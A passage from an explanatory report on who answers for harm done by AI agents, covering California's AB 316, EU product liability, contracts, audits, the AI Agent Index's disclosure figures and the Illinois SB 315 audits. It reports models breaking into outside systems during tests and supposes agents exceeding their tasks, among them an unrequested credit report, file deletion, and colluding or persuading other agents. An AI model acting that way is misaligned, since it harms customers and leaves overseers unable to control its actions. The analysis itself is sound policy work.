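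### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46. The law firm Baker Botts dates the change to 1 January 2026 and describes the ban as narrow but targeted. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, refers to cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

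The section doesn't create a new right to compensation, so an injured person still has to prove negligence or another claim. It may also change the outcome of few cases, because the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had won with the forbidden argument. The bill was a precaution against companies spending years testing the argument in court.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even when it was relevant to who caused the harm. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault.

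If both test cases reached a Californian court, the retailer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had invented the 60-day deadline on its own. In the leak case, it could still show that the supplier's update had introduced the fault and ask the court to consider the supplier's share of the blame.

### What contracts can settle

The companies behind an agent can agree in advance how to divide a loss. IMDA advises organisations to clarify each party's obligations, particularly on security, performance and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the organisation should reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk of using the agent.

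A contract between the retailer and its supplier doesn't bind the customer, however. She can still claim against the retailer, which then has to recover the money from the supplier. Under the EU directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit what it owes an injured person, but companies can reallocate the cost between themselves. For example, the maker of an agent can agree not to recover the money from a small software supplier whose component was defective.

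Limits on liability often matter more than who was at fault. Suppose the faulty update exposed the records of 2,000 customers and cost the retailer $150 per customer, or $300,000 in total. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees of $24,000, the retailer bears the other $276,000 even if the supplier admits the leak was entirely its fault. Having no cap doesn't help if the supplier has no money. The retailer should compare the cap with the harm the tool could cause, not the tool's price.

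Customers can also use contracts to get information that a supplier would otherwise keep to itself. The first three demands in this table come from IMDA; the other two, and all the effects on the leak, are invented.

| What to demand | How it would help with the leak |
|---|---|
| A description of what the product can do and how it handles data | The retailer would learn before buying that the tool can search every customer's records |
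| Narrow access keys and a separate identity for each agent | A key that opened only the logged-in customer's orders would have blocked the wrong record |
| Logs of tool calls and access to data | The retailer could establish exactly whose records the tool had returned, and when |
| Notice of updates, with time to test them | Engineers could have found the fault before customers did |
| Proof of insurance up to the liability cap | The supplier could pay what it had promised |

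A small retailer may not be able to make a large supplier accept these terms. IMDA suggests that an organisation in this position find another supplier, build the function itself, or limit what the agent does, for example by keeping sensitive data away from it. The retailer could write its own order search, which would cost more but involve one fewer company in any dispute over a leak.

### Who should bear the liability

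One view is that the deployer should answer for everything its agent does. The deployer chose to use the agent, profits from it and decides what it can access. The deployer is also the only company the customer knows. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* reflects this view, and IMDA holds that organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy.

If deployers are always liable, they may have to pay for faults they could neither see nor correct. A shop with ten employees can't inspect a language model, and if it always bears the loss, the model's developer has less reason to prevent another. Supporters of this rule can reply that the shop could have limited the agent's access, and that it can recover the money from whoever was at fault. The point about access is convincing for the leak, which a simple check would have prevented. But recovering the money depends on a contract that the shop may have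 been too small to negotiate.

Kolt instead proposes judging each party by how able it was to prevent the harm and what resources it has to remedy it. Relevant facts include who had the results of safety tests, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who has the technical and financial means to put things right. By this test, most of the responsibility for the leak would fall on the supplier, which knew about the update, and the retailer, which could have checked the records. The model's developer could have done much less to prevent the leak, though it may have the most money.

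This is fairer to the companies but potentially worse for the customer. To recover $250, she might have to find out how three companies had divided the work, while each blamed the others. The EU directive addresses this problem well by letting the injured person claim the whole amount from any liable company and leaving the companies to divide it afterwards. With that addition, the first two positions are compatible. The customer claims from the deployer, and the deployer recovers from its suppliers according to how much each could have done to prevent the harm. Considering a company's resources remains contentious, because it could make a rich company pay for harm it had little power to prevent.

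A third group of proposals would add new institutions. Registration would give each agent an identifier that leads to a responsible person or company. Kolt discusses such identifiers together with activity logs and real-time monitoring. A register would help when an honest company's agent makes a mistake and the victim can't tell whose it is. People who plan to misuse agents are the least likely to register them, but banks and shops could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Continuous monitoring by an outside body is harder to justify for a refund agent, since it would expose customers' conversations to another organisation.

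Unlike the other proposals, compulsory insurance would address the risk that the company at fault is bankrupt. Insurers have little experience of losses from agents, so they may set prices too high or exclude the worst risks. Insured companies may also become less careful, but insurers can counter this by charging less for agents with strict limits and making each company pay the first part of any loss. Insurance makes most sense where an agent could do far more damage than its owner could afford. The retailer can probably absorb $6,000 in false refunds, but a small company whose agent controls factory equipment could not pay for a serious injury.

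The most radical proposal is to give agents a legal status of their own. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, describes AI agents as autonomous, legally identifiable business entities. A blockchain system would confiscate a deposit if an agent broke the rules. Ruan belongs to the foundation that promotes the digital token used in this system, so he has a vested interest in the idea.

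Giving an agent separate legal status could protect its owner at victims' expense. If a refund agent were its own legal entity with a deposit of $5,000, and a leak caused $300,000 of harm, the victims would receive less than two cents per dollar lost. Supporters can point out that companies are legal entities that also limit their owners' liability, and can propose much larger deposits. But a sufficiently large deposit would serve the same purpose as insurance, and the owner could provide it without making the agent a legal entity. The case for separate status is therefore weak, at least for agents that work for an identifiable company.

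### Blaming the nearest person, or the agent

Even if the retailer compensates the customer, its managers may look for someone to blame. Suppose the agent misreads a damage report and proposes a $400 refund that the customer isn't owed. Employee 218 approves it, and the log contains her name. The approval screen left out the report and she had 20 requests to review that hour, but the managers could easily conclude that she was at fault.

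*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) summarises the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's account of the "moral crumple zone", in which human operators absorb the blame for failures of systems they could not meaningfully control. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Human approval can make this problem worse, because it attaches a person's name to every mistake.

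Before blaming the employee, the retailer should ask whether she had the information, time and authority to refuse. If most of her colleagues would approve the same request on the same screen, the fault lies with whoever designed the screen or set the workload. If she ignored a clear warning that her colleagues usually notice, it would be fair to hold her partly responsible.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake of blaming the agent. An agent can't answer for the harm it causes or make amends, so they argue that making it accountable eliminates responsibility instead of sharing it. Ordinary language encourages this mistake. A manager who reports that "the agent decided to ignore the policy" makes it sound as if an employee had misbehaved. "We released an agent that could answer without checking the policy" describes the same event but prompts the reader to ask who allowed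 it. They call the first kind of description "responsibility laundering" when it moves blame away from the people who set up the system, whether or not anyone intends it to.

They find similar language in the EU AI Act, which prohibits systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative" techniques, as if software had purposes. They worry that investigators will look for the system's intention instead of examining what it did and who configured it. The risk seems modest, because the Act places its duties on providers and deployers and, as they note, doesn't require either to have intended significant harm. Their paper is a conceptual analysis, so it can't show that different wording would have changed how anyone built or ran an agent.

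Their remedy is to make every output traceable to a named, accountable person. This could easily create a new crumple zone, since nobody can control each of the refund agent's 8,000 daily steps. It is more reasonable to name a person for each decision that shapes the agent's behaviour, such as its spending limit, tools and release. The head of customer service can fairly answer for the $100 limit because she can change it, whereas Employee 218 can't change the limit, the screen or the model.

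### Questions that current law leaves open

Suppose the retailer had tested 3,000 requests without a leak, followed IMDA's and the five countries' guidance, and checked the owner of every record, but an unusual fault still exposed a customer's address. A negligence ruling on these facts would show whether following voluntary guidance counts as enough care, or whether courts expect more of a company that lets an agent handle personal data.

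California's ban stops a company from arguing that its agent acted autonomously, but the company may still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. Suppose the retailer tells an agent to recover a mistaken refund, and the agent reports the customer to a credit agency, which nobody had imagined it would do. If the harm was unforeseeable only because the agent chose its own plan, the two arguments are almost the same. A court would have to decide whether the retailer needed to foresee this particular action or only the general risk that an agent with such tools would do something harmful.

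The same problem arises in the EU with defects that nobody could have discovered. The family's agent might, for example, have deleted their photographs after reading an unusual file name that no tester had tried. The manufacturer may have a defence if the defect is the agent's reaction to that name. But the defect could also be described as an unpredictable model's ability to permanently delete files without a backup, which the manufacturer could easily have discovered. A court would have to choose between these descriptions, and the second seems closer to the directive's aim of making manufacturers answer for unexpected behaviour.

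Updating an agent may change which liability rules apply to it. Suppose a company started selling an agent in November 2026 and replaces its model in March 2027. The 1985 directive covers the original product, but the European Parliament and Council's new rules treat a substantial modification as putting the product on the market again. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or changes its nature. A claim over harm in April 2027 would test whether a routine model upgrade meets that definition, and the answer would affect almost every agent already in use.

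Finally, courts may have to settle disputes over bargains made between two agents. Suppose a customer's shopping agent persuades the retailer's agent to promise $400 for the $250 coffee machine, and the retailer refuses to pay. A court would have to decide whether the promise binds the retailer, even though no human made it and a sensible customer would have recognised it as a mistake. Kolt adds that one company might have developed and operated both agents. A human agent who secretly helped the other side would breach a duty of loyalty. No such duty yet clearly applies to the company behind the two AI agents, and a court could use the retailer's case to decide whether one should.

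## Checking from outside whether developers do what they say

A court usually examines an agent only after it has harmed someone. Customers, business buyers and regulators want to know earlier whether a developer limits, tests and supervises its agents, but they can't normally see its code or logs. They have to rely on what the developer publishes, or on someone they trust to inspect its systems.

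### What developers publish about 30 leading agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* records the information publicly available about 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that anyone could use without programming and that either attracted wide interest or came from a large or prominent developer. The list has 12 chat products, 5 agents that mainly operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. The retailer's refund agent would not qualify because it does one job inside one company.

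Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total, on subjects from its price to its emergency stop. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry. The researchers relied on public information and corrections from developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to check their entries.

| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
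| Safety-related fields with no public information | 135 of 240 |
| Agents with a system card of their own | 4 of 30 |
| Agents with frontier levels of autonomy whose developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself | 4 of 13 |
| Agents with no published results from internal safety tests | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information on testing by third parties | 23 of 30 |
| Agents with published scores on capability benchmarks | 9 of 30 |

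The figure for the 13 most autonomous agents comes from the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary on the project's website. A system card is a developer's description of a system and of how the developer evaluated it. The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Eight of the fields for each agent covered safety: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight. The products of two Chinese-founded companies, Moonshot AI and Manus, had information in only one field.

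Developers were much more open about subjects other than safety. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. If 135 of those were safety fields, the remaining 92 were among the other 1,110 fields, which means about 8% of the non-safety fields were empty, compared with 56% of the safety fields.

Many developers publish safety information about the language model but little about the agent built on it, according to Staufer's comments in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. This matters because an agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect its behaviour. In the invented leak case, an outside supplier's search tool returned the wrong customer's record, a fault that no evaluation of the language model alone would have revealed.

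### Why missing disclosure does not prove missing practice

The researchers wrote "None found" where they could find no public information, and "None" only where they could confirm that something did not exist. A developer with "None found" under safety evaluations may have run thorough tests and kept the results private.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of developers test their agents for safety and 30% of those publish the results. Then 18% of all developers would publish, which is close to the 5 in 30 agents with published results. Of the 82% that published nothing, 51% would still have tested their agents, compared with 60% of all developers. Publishing nothing would therefore be only weak evidence that a developer had not tested.

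The gap may be particularly misleading for business platforms, which lacked information in 66% of their safety fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Business software companies often share security reports with customers under confidentiality agreements, so researchers who use public sources can't count them. Staufer and colleagues also searched only in English and Mandarin. They found a published safety framework for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, but they point out that the others may comply with standards without documenting it publicly.

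Developers' replies did little to settle the matter. By publication, 23% had responded in some form, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The low response is somewhat discouraging, because a company with good evidence could have sent a link in a few minutes. But replying was voluntary, and some companies may not want to help an outside group rate them.

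Disclosure doesn't prove good practice either, because the researchers recorded what companies published without checking whether it was true. They describe the contrast between detailed capability claims and thin safety evidence as a weaker form of "safety washing". The term fairly describes the effect on a reader, but the data can't show that companies intend to mislead. Some companies may worry that details of their defences would help attackers. This is a better reason for withholding the exact rules of a filter than for withholding the fact that an agent runs in a sandbox.

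The project's website, AI Agent Index, still presented the 2025 edition in June 2026. Some counts changed after that edition's first release. For example, the number of fields without information was 198 in the University of Cambridge's February announcement and 227 in the later conference paper. The 2025 edition also predates the EU's transparency rules for agents that deal with people, which began to apply in August. At the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and some may have changed since the rules began to apply.

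Outsiders can check a few claims without the developer's help. Anyone can start a conversation with an agent and see whether it identifies itself as AI. Of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent attached a digital signature to its requests, which lets a website verify that they came from that agent. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Controls inside the company, such as a spending limit, are much harder to check from outside.

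### Five ways to check, and what each can miss

The table compares five kinds of evidence. The two rows on certification describe how commercial certification usually works, and individual arrangements may differ.

| Method | What the checker sees | Who pays | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Only what the company chooses to write | The company | Failures, and policies that nobody follows |
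| Published evaluation | Test results, and sometimes the methods | Usually the company | Unfavourable tests, and changes made after testing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Policies, records and interviews about how the organisation manages AI | The organisation seeking the certificate | How a particular agent behaves, and anything outside the certificate's scope |
| AIUC-1 certification | Evidence that an agent meets the standard's controls | The company seeking the certificate | Tools or settings that someone changes after the assessment |
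| Independent audit | Internal records, and the system itself if the law or contract allows | Usually the audited company | Anything outside the agreed scope, and findings removed before publication |

Certifying a company's data security is different from evaluating how its AI agents behave. HubSpot, a business software company, offers a platform called Breeze where customers can set up agents. HubSpot lists certifications and compliance with security and privacy rules, and an outside firm has tested the system by trying to break into it. But Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for that test. A buyer could reasonably conclude that HubSpot takes data security seriously, but not that a Breeze agent will handle a misleading email correctly.

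Even HubSpot can't fully answer that question, because each customer decides what its agent does and whether actions need approval. The customer can't inspect the underlying model. Someone therefore has to evaluate the finished agent where it will be used, and the deployer is usually best placed to arrange this.

To see how the methods differ, suppose an online marketplace wants to sell the retailer's goods and asks for proof that a person approves all compensation above $100. Nobody at the retailer has noticed that its limit covers refunds but not store vouchers. In this invented case:

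- The retailer's own description would honestly repeat the mistake.
- Its published tests would show the payment tool working perfectly, because the team never tested vouchers.
- An ISO/IEC 42001 assessor would find a written policy, a named owner and regular reviews. The assessor might ask about vouchers, but would not necessarily examine each of the agent's tools.
- An AIUC-1 assessor would have more reason to find the problem, because of the control on unauthorised actions that Joshi and colleagues cite.
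- An independent auditor would find it if the marketplace asked for an audit of all compensation, but could easily miss it in an audit of "refund payments".

The wording of the question therefore matters as much as the method. The marketplace should ask for a list of every way the agent can give a customer something of value, and have the auditor check that list against the agent's permissions.

The auditor should also get the list of payments from the payment provider, since the retailer's own log might be incomplete. At 100 large requests a day, there are up to 36,500 payments above the limit each year, and software can compare all of them with the approval records. Software can't judge whether staff reviewed the requests properly, so the auditor has to re-examine a random sample. If staff wrongly approved 2% of the payments, a sample of 60 would have a 70% chance of including at least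 one mistake (1 − 0.98^60), and a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance. These figures assume a random sample, so they don't apply if the retailer chooses which payments to include.

In most of these arrangements, the company being examined pays the auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, although a reputation for missing problems would make its reports less valuable. The marketplace could avoid this conflict by choosing and paying the auditor itself, but a small customer usually can't afford to.

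### The audits that Illinois will require

Illinois wrote some of these protections into law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers will have to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the report to the state. California and New York require no independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

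The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the bill, gives more detail on how the audits would work. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

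The same text gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that the enacted law includes this access. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. It may also remove trade secrets and security details from the published report, but must describe the kind of information it removed and why. The public therefore depends on the auditor to object if a redaction hides an important failure.

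The audit's scope is a more serious limitation. The audit covers the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, as DLA Piper (2026) explains. These frameworks describe how developers manage catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists what a framework must cover but largely leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that keeps modest promises could therefore get a clean report and look better than one that falls short of ambitious promises.

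These audits will also reveal little about ordinary agents. An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its procedure for cyberattack risks without examining how its model behaves in a refund system.

A developer that fails to have the audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large frontier developers have at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of that. The largest developers earn far more, so publicity is probably a stronger incentive than the fine. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that developers can instead comply through an equivalent federal standard, but only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois.

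According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), how California implements its law, SB 53, may influence rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If other states copy California's approach without audits, Illinois may be the only state to require an outside check.

### The six companies that agreed to hire auditors

Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September have promised to hire external auditors a year earlier than Illinois requires. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do this and to form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By the same date, they will announce how they plan to introduce controls that stop models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. These controls are relevant to agents because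 several of these companies' models broke into outside systems during tests last summer.

The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by then.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the announced deadlines is for publishing an audit. The dates also allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. That could be useful if the auditor helps to identify weak standards, but an auditor who helps to write the standards will find it harder to criticise them later.

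On 1 January, outsiders may be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor. To judge the audit's value, they would also need to know who the auditor is, which systems it can examine, and whether it can publish an unfavourable conclusion without the company's permission.

An industry body might provide more independence. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed the idea, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees US brokers. If every developer paid a fixed fee to such a body, no company could threaten to take its business to a more lenient auditor. But the companies could still influence the body's rules and budget, so its governing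 board would need members who don't work for them.

### How many organisations keep a register or approval rules

Audits and disclosures mostly concern the companies that sell AI. Organisations that use agents also need basic records, such as a register of their agents and written rules on who approves what. Adoption figures are easy to find but don't show whether companies have these records. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Raji and Bashir cite KPMG, which reported that the share of organisations deploying agents rose from 11% to 42% between the first and third quarters of 2025.

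Both figures come from consultancies that sell advice on AI, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such estimates are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. A company experimenting with one agent also has less need for a register than one running fifty. Russo and Choi's review of voluntary filings is closer to actual practice, but its figures concern risk assessments, not registers.

A survey would have to do more than ask managers whether they keep a register of agents. If a retailer's spreadsheet lists 12 agents but its identity system shows 19 with active accounts, its manager could truthfully answer "yes" even though nobody is tracking seven of them. A better survey would ask for the number of agents on the register, the number with active accounts and the date of the last update. For approval rules, it could ask for the most recent request that someone refused. An independent researcher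 should choose the companies at random and report how many declined to answer, because those with no register are probably the least likely to respond.

### Whether governance reduces harm

Even a perfect survey would show only how common a practice is, not whether it prevents failures. The research that Raji and Bashir reviewed offers little evidence on whether practices prevent failures, since the only empirical paper collected practitioners' views on governing agents.

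The evidence is better for individual controls, such as the monitoring tool that made attacks on one agent much less likely to cause harm. But registers, named owners and certificates work indirectly, by making it more likely that somebody installs such a tool and keeps it working, and experiments on the tool can't show whether they have that effect.

Comparing companies' reported failures could give the wrong answer about whether governance practices reduce failures. Suppose one company has 200 agent failures a year and notices 30% of them, while another has 100 and notices 80% because it keeps better logs. The first company reports 60 failures and the second reports 80, so the better-governed company looks worse. Comparisons could also make the practices look more effective than they are. Careful companies may adopt more of them and also choose safer tasks, so they would have fewer failures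 even if the practices did nothing.

A randomised study could avoid both problems. To test the rule that a named owner must approve every new tool or wider permission, researchers could proceed like this:

1. They recruit teams at different companies that run similar agents, such as refund agents, and don't yet have the rule.
2. They randomly choose half the teams to adopt it now. The others adopt it six months later.
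3. They define a failure in advance, for instance a wrong payment or a disclosure of someone else's data.
4. Outside reviewers examine 100 randomly chosen cases from each team without knowing which group it belongs to. Every team gets the same scrutiny, so better logs don't make a team look worse.
5. They compare both the number of failures and the money lost, because a rule might prevent a few expensive mistakes and leave the cheap ones unchanged.

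The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose that 4% of cases go wrong without the rule, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. If all cases were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

7.84 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The factor 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. But cases from the same team tend to resemble each other. With 100 cases per team and even a slight correlation of 0.01, the number of cases needed in each group roughly doubles to 2,260, or 23 teams. At three minutes a case, reviewing all 4,600 cases in the two groups would take 230 hours, which is feasible.

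Halving the failure rate is a lot to expect from an approval rule, though. The researchers would need about 105 teams in each group to detect a fall from 4% to 3%. Companies might also be reluctant to let outsiders count their mistakes, so an insurer or a large software platform with many similar customers may be better placed to run the study. The study would still provide almost no evidence about very rare disasters, which might not occur in either group.

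The Illinois audits are unlikely to fill this gap. The largest developers offer their models nationwide and would all have to comply at about the same time, so there would be no similar group of unaudited developers to compare them with. If incidents fell after 2028, the cause could be the audits, better models or stricter customers.
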